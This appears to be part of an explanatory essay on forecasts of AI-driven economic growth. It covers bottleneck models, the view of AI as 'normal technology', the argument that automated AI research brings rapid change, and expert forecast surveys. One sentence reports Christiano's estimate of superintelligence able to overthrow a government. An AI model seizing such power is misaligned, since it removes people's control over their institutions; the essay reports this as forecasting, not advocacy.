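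Imagine a restaurant with 100 staff, of whom 50 cook and 50 deliver. Every meal needs the same amount of both kinds of work. If a machine starts cooking for nothing, the 50 cooks can switch to deliveries and the restaurant can sell twice as many meals. It can't do better than that however fast the machine is, because all 100 people are now delivering. In general:

highest possible output = 1 ÷ share of the work that still needs people

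The last column of the table shows how fast output would grow if the most recent ten percentage points of automation had taken a decade.

| Share of work that has become free | Highest possible output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8% |
| 80% | 5 times | 4.1% |
| 90% | 10 times | 7.2% |
| 99% | 100 times | 27% |

Automation proceeds at the same pace in every row, yet growth rises from about 1 percent to 27 percent. Ten percentage points of automation raise growth much more when people do hardly any of the work than when they still do most of it. Someone living through the first half would see growth below 2 percent a year and might reasonably conclude that automation was not very important.

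The restaurant example is too optimistic in assuming that the cooks can drive and that customers want twice as many meals, but too pessimistic in assuming that nothing can make up for a shortage of drivers, since some customers could collect their own food. The elasticity of substitution between cooking and delivery is zero in the example. If it were 0.5, making half the work free could raise output fourfold instead of twofold. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the two groups disagree largely about how much such bottlenecks limit growth.

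### Small effects now, large effects later

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) includes bottlenecks, or "weak links", in a full model of the American economy. In the model, firms use people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. Research also consists of tasks, and it produces ideas that improve the machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and this produces more ideas.

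In this model, automating a task brings no gain on the day it happens. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the person would have. Suppose a person can process a batch of invoices for £100, and a machine's cost has just fallen to the same amount. The firm switches and at first saves nothing. But if the machine improves 3 percent a year faster than the person would have, then for every £100 a person would cost, the machine costs about £74 after ten years and £41 after thirty.

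Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If American firms had automated nothing new after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, because the tasks left to people would have limited overall growth.

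They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite around 2060. Income cannot actually become infinite, so the model must stop applying before then, but growth would already have far exceeded anything in the historical record. The explosion happens only when machines take over the last weak links. Even in this extreme case it is more than thirty years away, so unremarkable figures in 2026 do not rule it out.

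The exact dates deserve little confidence. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, and they call this measurement "heroic". Their estimate of the gap between machines and people fell from 5 points or more in January 2026 to 3 by March. The scenarios have also kept changing. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the fastest scenario that Jones presented in the summer had growth reaching 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to assume.

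Today's productivity figures cannot settle that disagreement. It is more useful to track which tasks AI still fails at, and whether their number is falling in care homes and on building sites as well as in software.

### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2025 essay that AI is "normal technology". They meant that it is like electricity and the internet, which are normal but have had large effects. They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into useful products and from getting those products adopted. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but hospitals, courts and factories take longer to change because people and institutions adapt slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to unfold over decades.

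The experience of the 2010s supports cautious forecasts about how soon AI will be adopted. Driverless cars, automated call centres and AI radiology all arrived later than forecasters expected, often because the technology couldn't do every part of the job or because rules governing the work slowed its use.

Arjun Ramani, a journalist at The Economist, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, make a related argument in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. They start from the observation that income per person in the world's leading economy has never grown at a trend rate above 3 percent a year, despite steam, electricity and computers. They say only strong evidence would justify expecting something hugely different.

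Most of the obstacles they list are not about intelligence. Much expert knowledge has never been written down. A chef, for example, may be unable to explain what makes a dish work. People may want a human teacher or nurse for the human contact. Governments can also block technology that already works. London still pays Underground drivers nearly twice the national median wage, although technology that could partly or wholly replace them has existed for decades. Housing, energy, transport and health care, which are heavily regulated and involve a lot of physical work, make up more than a third of the American economy.

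These obstacles leave room for a very large change. Under the restaurant formula, output could triple if a third of the economy never improved and everything else became free. Tripling over twenty years would mean growth of about 5.6 percent a year, more than twice the recent American rate.

Ramani and Wang's technical arguments have held up poorly. In 2023, they cited an analysis that called another tenfold increase in computing for training impractical because it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies will spend more than that on AI in 2026 alone. They also doubted that AI could get far beyond the knowledge in its training text, but models have since solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. Their arguments about institutions have held up much better, because improving the models does not change planning laws.

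The usual reply is that AI will soon automate AI research, and that the resulting much better systems will find ways around the other obstacles. Ramani and Wang answer that the same obstacles make research hard to automate, an argument that was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now.

### The case for rapid change

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

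Patel's main reason is the progress of AI in mathematics. In 2023 the leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the subject. Models do best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of AI research. For example, researchers can measure whether a new training method makes a model better at predicting unseen text. Patel thinks AI research may suit machines even more than mathematics does, because a laboratory can benefit from a method without understanding why it works.

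There are signs that AI has started to speed up AI research. Patel reports that the evaluation group METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

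In growth models, this could matter a great deal. The long-run growth equation from the section on research includes β, which measures how much research depends on equipment. Raising β from 0.21 to 0.4 would raise productivity growth from 2.1 to 8 percent a year, and raising it to 0.45 would bring growth to 17 percent. At 0.5, growth would no longer settle at a steady rate, and each round of ideas and computers would come faster than the last.

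But that equation multiplies equipment and people together, which implies that enough computing can make up for any shortage of researchers. That isn't true if research has bottlenecks. Suppose half the time in an AI project goes to thinking and writing code, and the other half to waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. Making the first half instantaneous would only double the project's speed. AI could speed it up further by choosing more informative experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

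Nathan Lambert, who writes about the development of language models, accepts much of the evidence but draws a different conclusion in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). Lambert expects language models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years, which will make experiments far easier, but does not think the resulting models will be dramatically different in nature.

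Others object that general intelligence is hard to score, so a laboratory that optimises for a test can end up with a model that is good at little else. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that researchers have measures that are hard to fake, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Patel adds that advances have spread well beyond their original purpose, as the transformer did after Google developed it for translation. Patel concedes that current models are worse than people at almost everything and cannot yet do a video editor's job.

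The argument for rapid change depends on AI research speeding up a great deal within the next few years, not on AI first being useful in most jobs. Slow progress in those jobs is therefore weak evidence against it, but the argument will be much less plausible if research does not speed up. Patel's argument is also mostly about what AI will be able to do. Even if research does speed up, firms and governments would still have to let AI do the work for it to change the economy.

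### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). In April and May 2026 it asked when a majority of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. It defined this as a system on sale that beats 90 percent of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

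The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. Taken at face value, the experts' figures imply a 40 percent chance (half of 80 percent) that such a system will exist by 2050, though news reports can easily turn this into "experts expect human-level AI by 2050".

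They nevertheless expected large effects sooner. Asked how AI would compare with other technologies by 2040, experts on average gave the following odds:

| AI's importance by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Technology of the century, like electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Technology of the millennium, like agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Technology of the epoch, like the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

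The experts give a 70 percent chance that by 2040 AI will be at least as important as electricity. Deep learning will then be 28 years old, counting from AlexNet. When electricity was that age, in 1910, motors drove only about a quarter of American factory machinery, so the experts expect AI to become important faster than electricity did.

Both groups had become more confident since the summer of 2025. They may also have underestimated the pace of technical progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80 percent success. Mythos reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. The panel also answered before the mathematical results of the autumn, which changed Patel's mind.

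People who follow AI research closely tend to give much earlier dates. On 27 November 2026, Patel hosted a debate between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil saw around a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo put the chance at more than 50 percent.

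Kokotajlo thinks AI companies will probably automate their research in 2027, and that progress will then accelerate sharply. Erdil's main doubt is whether better software alone could sustain that acceleration for long with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, still well before the panel's date for a less demanding milestone.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, has a forecast closer to Kokotajlo's. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year.

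An average of these forecasts would mean little, because they are about different events and podcast guests are often chosen for their striking views. Even Erdil, the sceptic in the debate, gives a one-in-five chance to something that would change the world within about two years. Some of the claims can be checked by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects more modest advances by then, including robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games.

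### Do smaller transformations come first?

If AI had to match electricity's effect on the economy before it could match the Industrial Revolution's, forecasters could use figures for firms and industries to see the larger change coming well in advance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels of transformative change, but find the historical evidence inconclusive on whether the lower levels come first.

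Steam power and the domestication of plants both began as single technologies with limited uses and later led to the most radical changes on record. Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare but did not directly lead to broader change, so a technology can stop at a lower level of change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also think a sudden advance could have radical effects without smaller ones first, and that this would require quite different preparation from a gradual rise.

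The bottleneck table suggests that the amount of warning depends on how fast automation spreads. If it spreads by ten percentage points a decade, growth passes 4 percent many years before it approaches 30 percent, and the rise would be obvious. There would be almost no time between those two growth rates if AI went from doing a tenth of the economy's work to nearly all of it in three years. Automated AI research makes this faster path more plausible, because it could begin inside a few companies that employ a tiny share of the workforce and would barely show up in national output figures.

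Physical work and regulation would probably still slow the economic effects. However capable AI becomes, people or machines will have to build the power stations and robots, and regulators will have to approve new drugs. A large advance in AI could therefore come several years before a comparable rise in output.

AI could cause harm before it brings large economic gains. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because production needs every link to work and an attacker needs to break only one. A system that is superhuman at software but mediocre at everything else might add little to national output, yet it could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.
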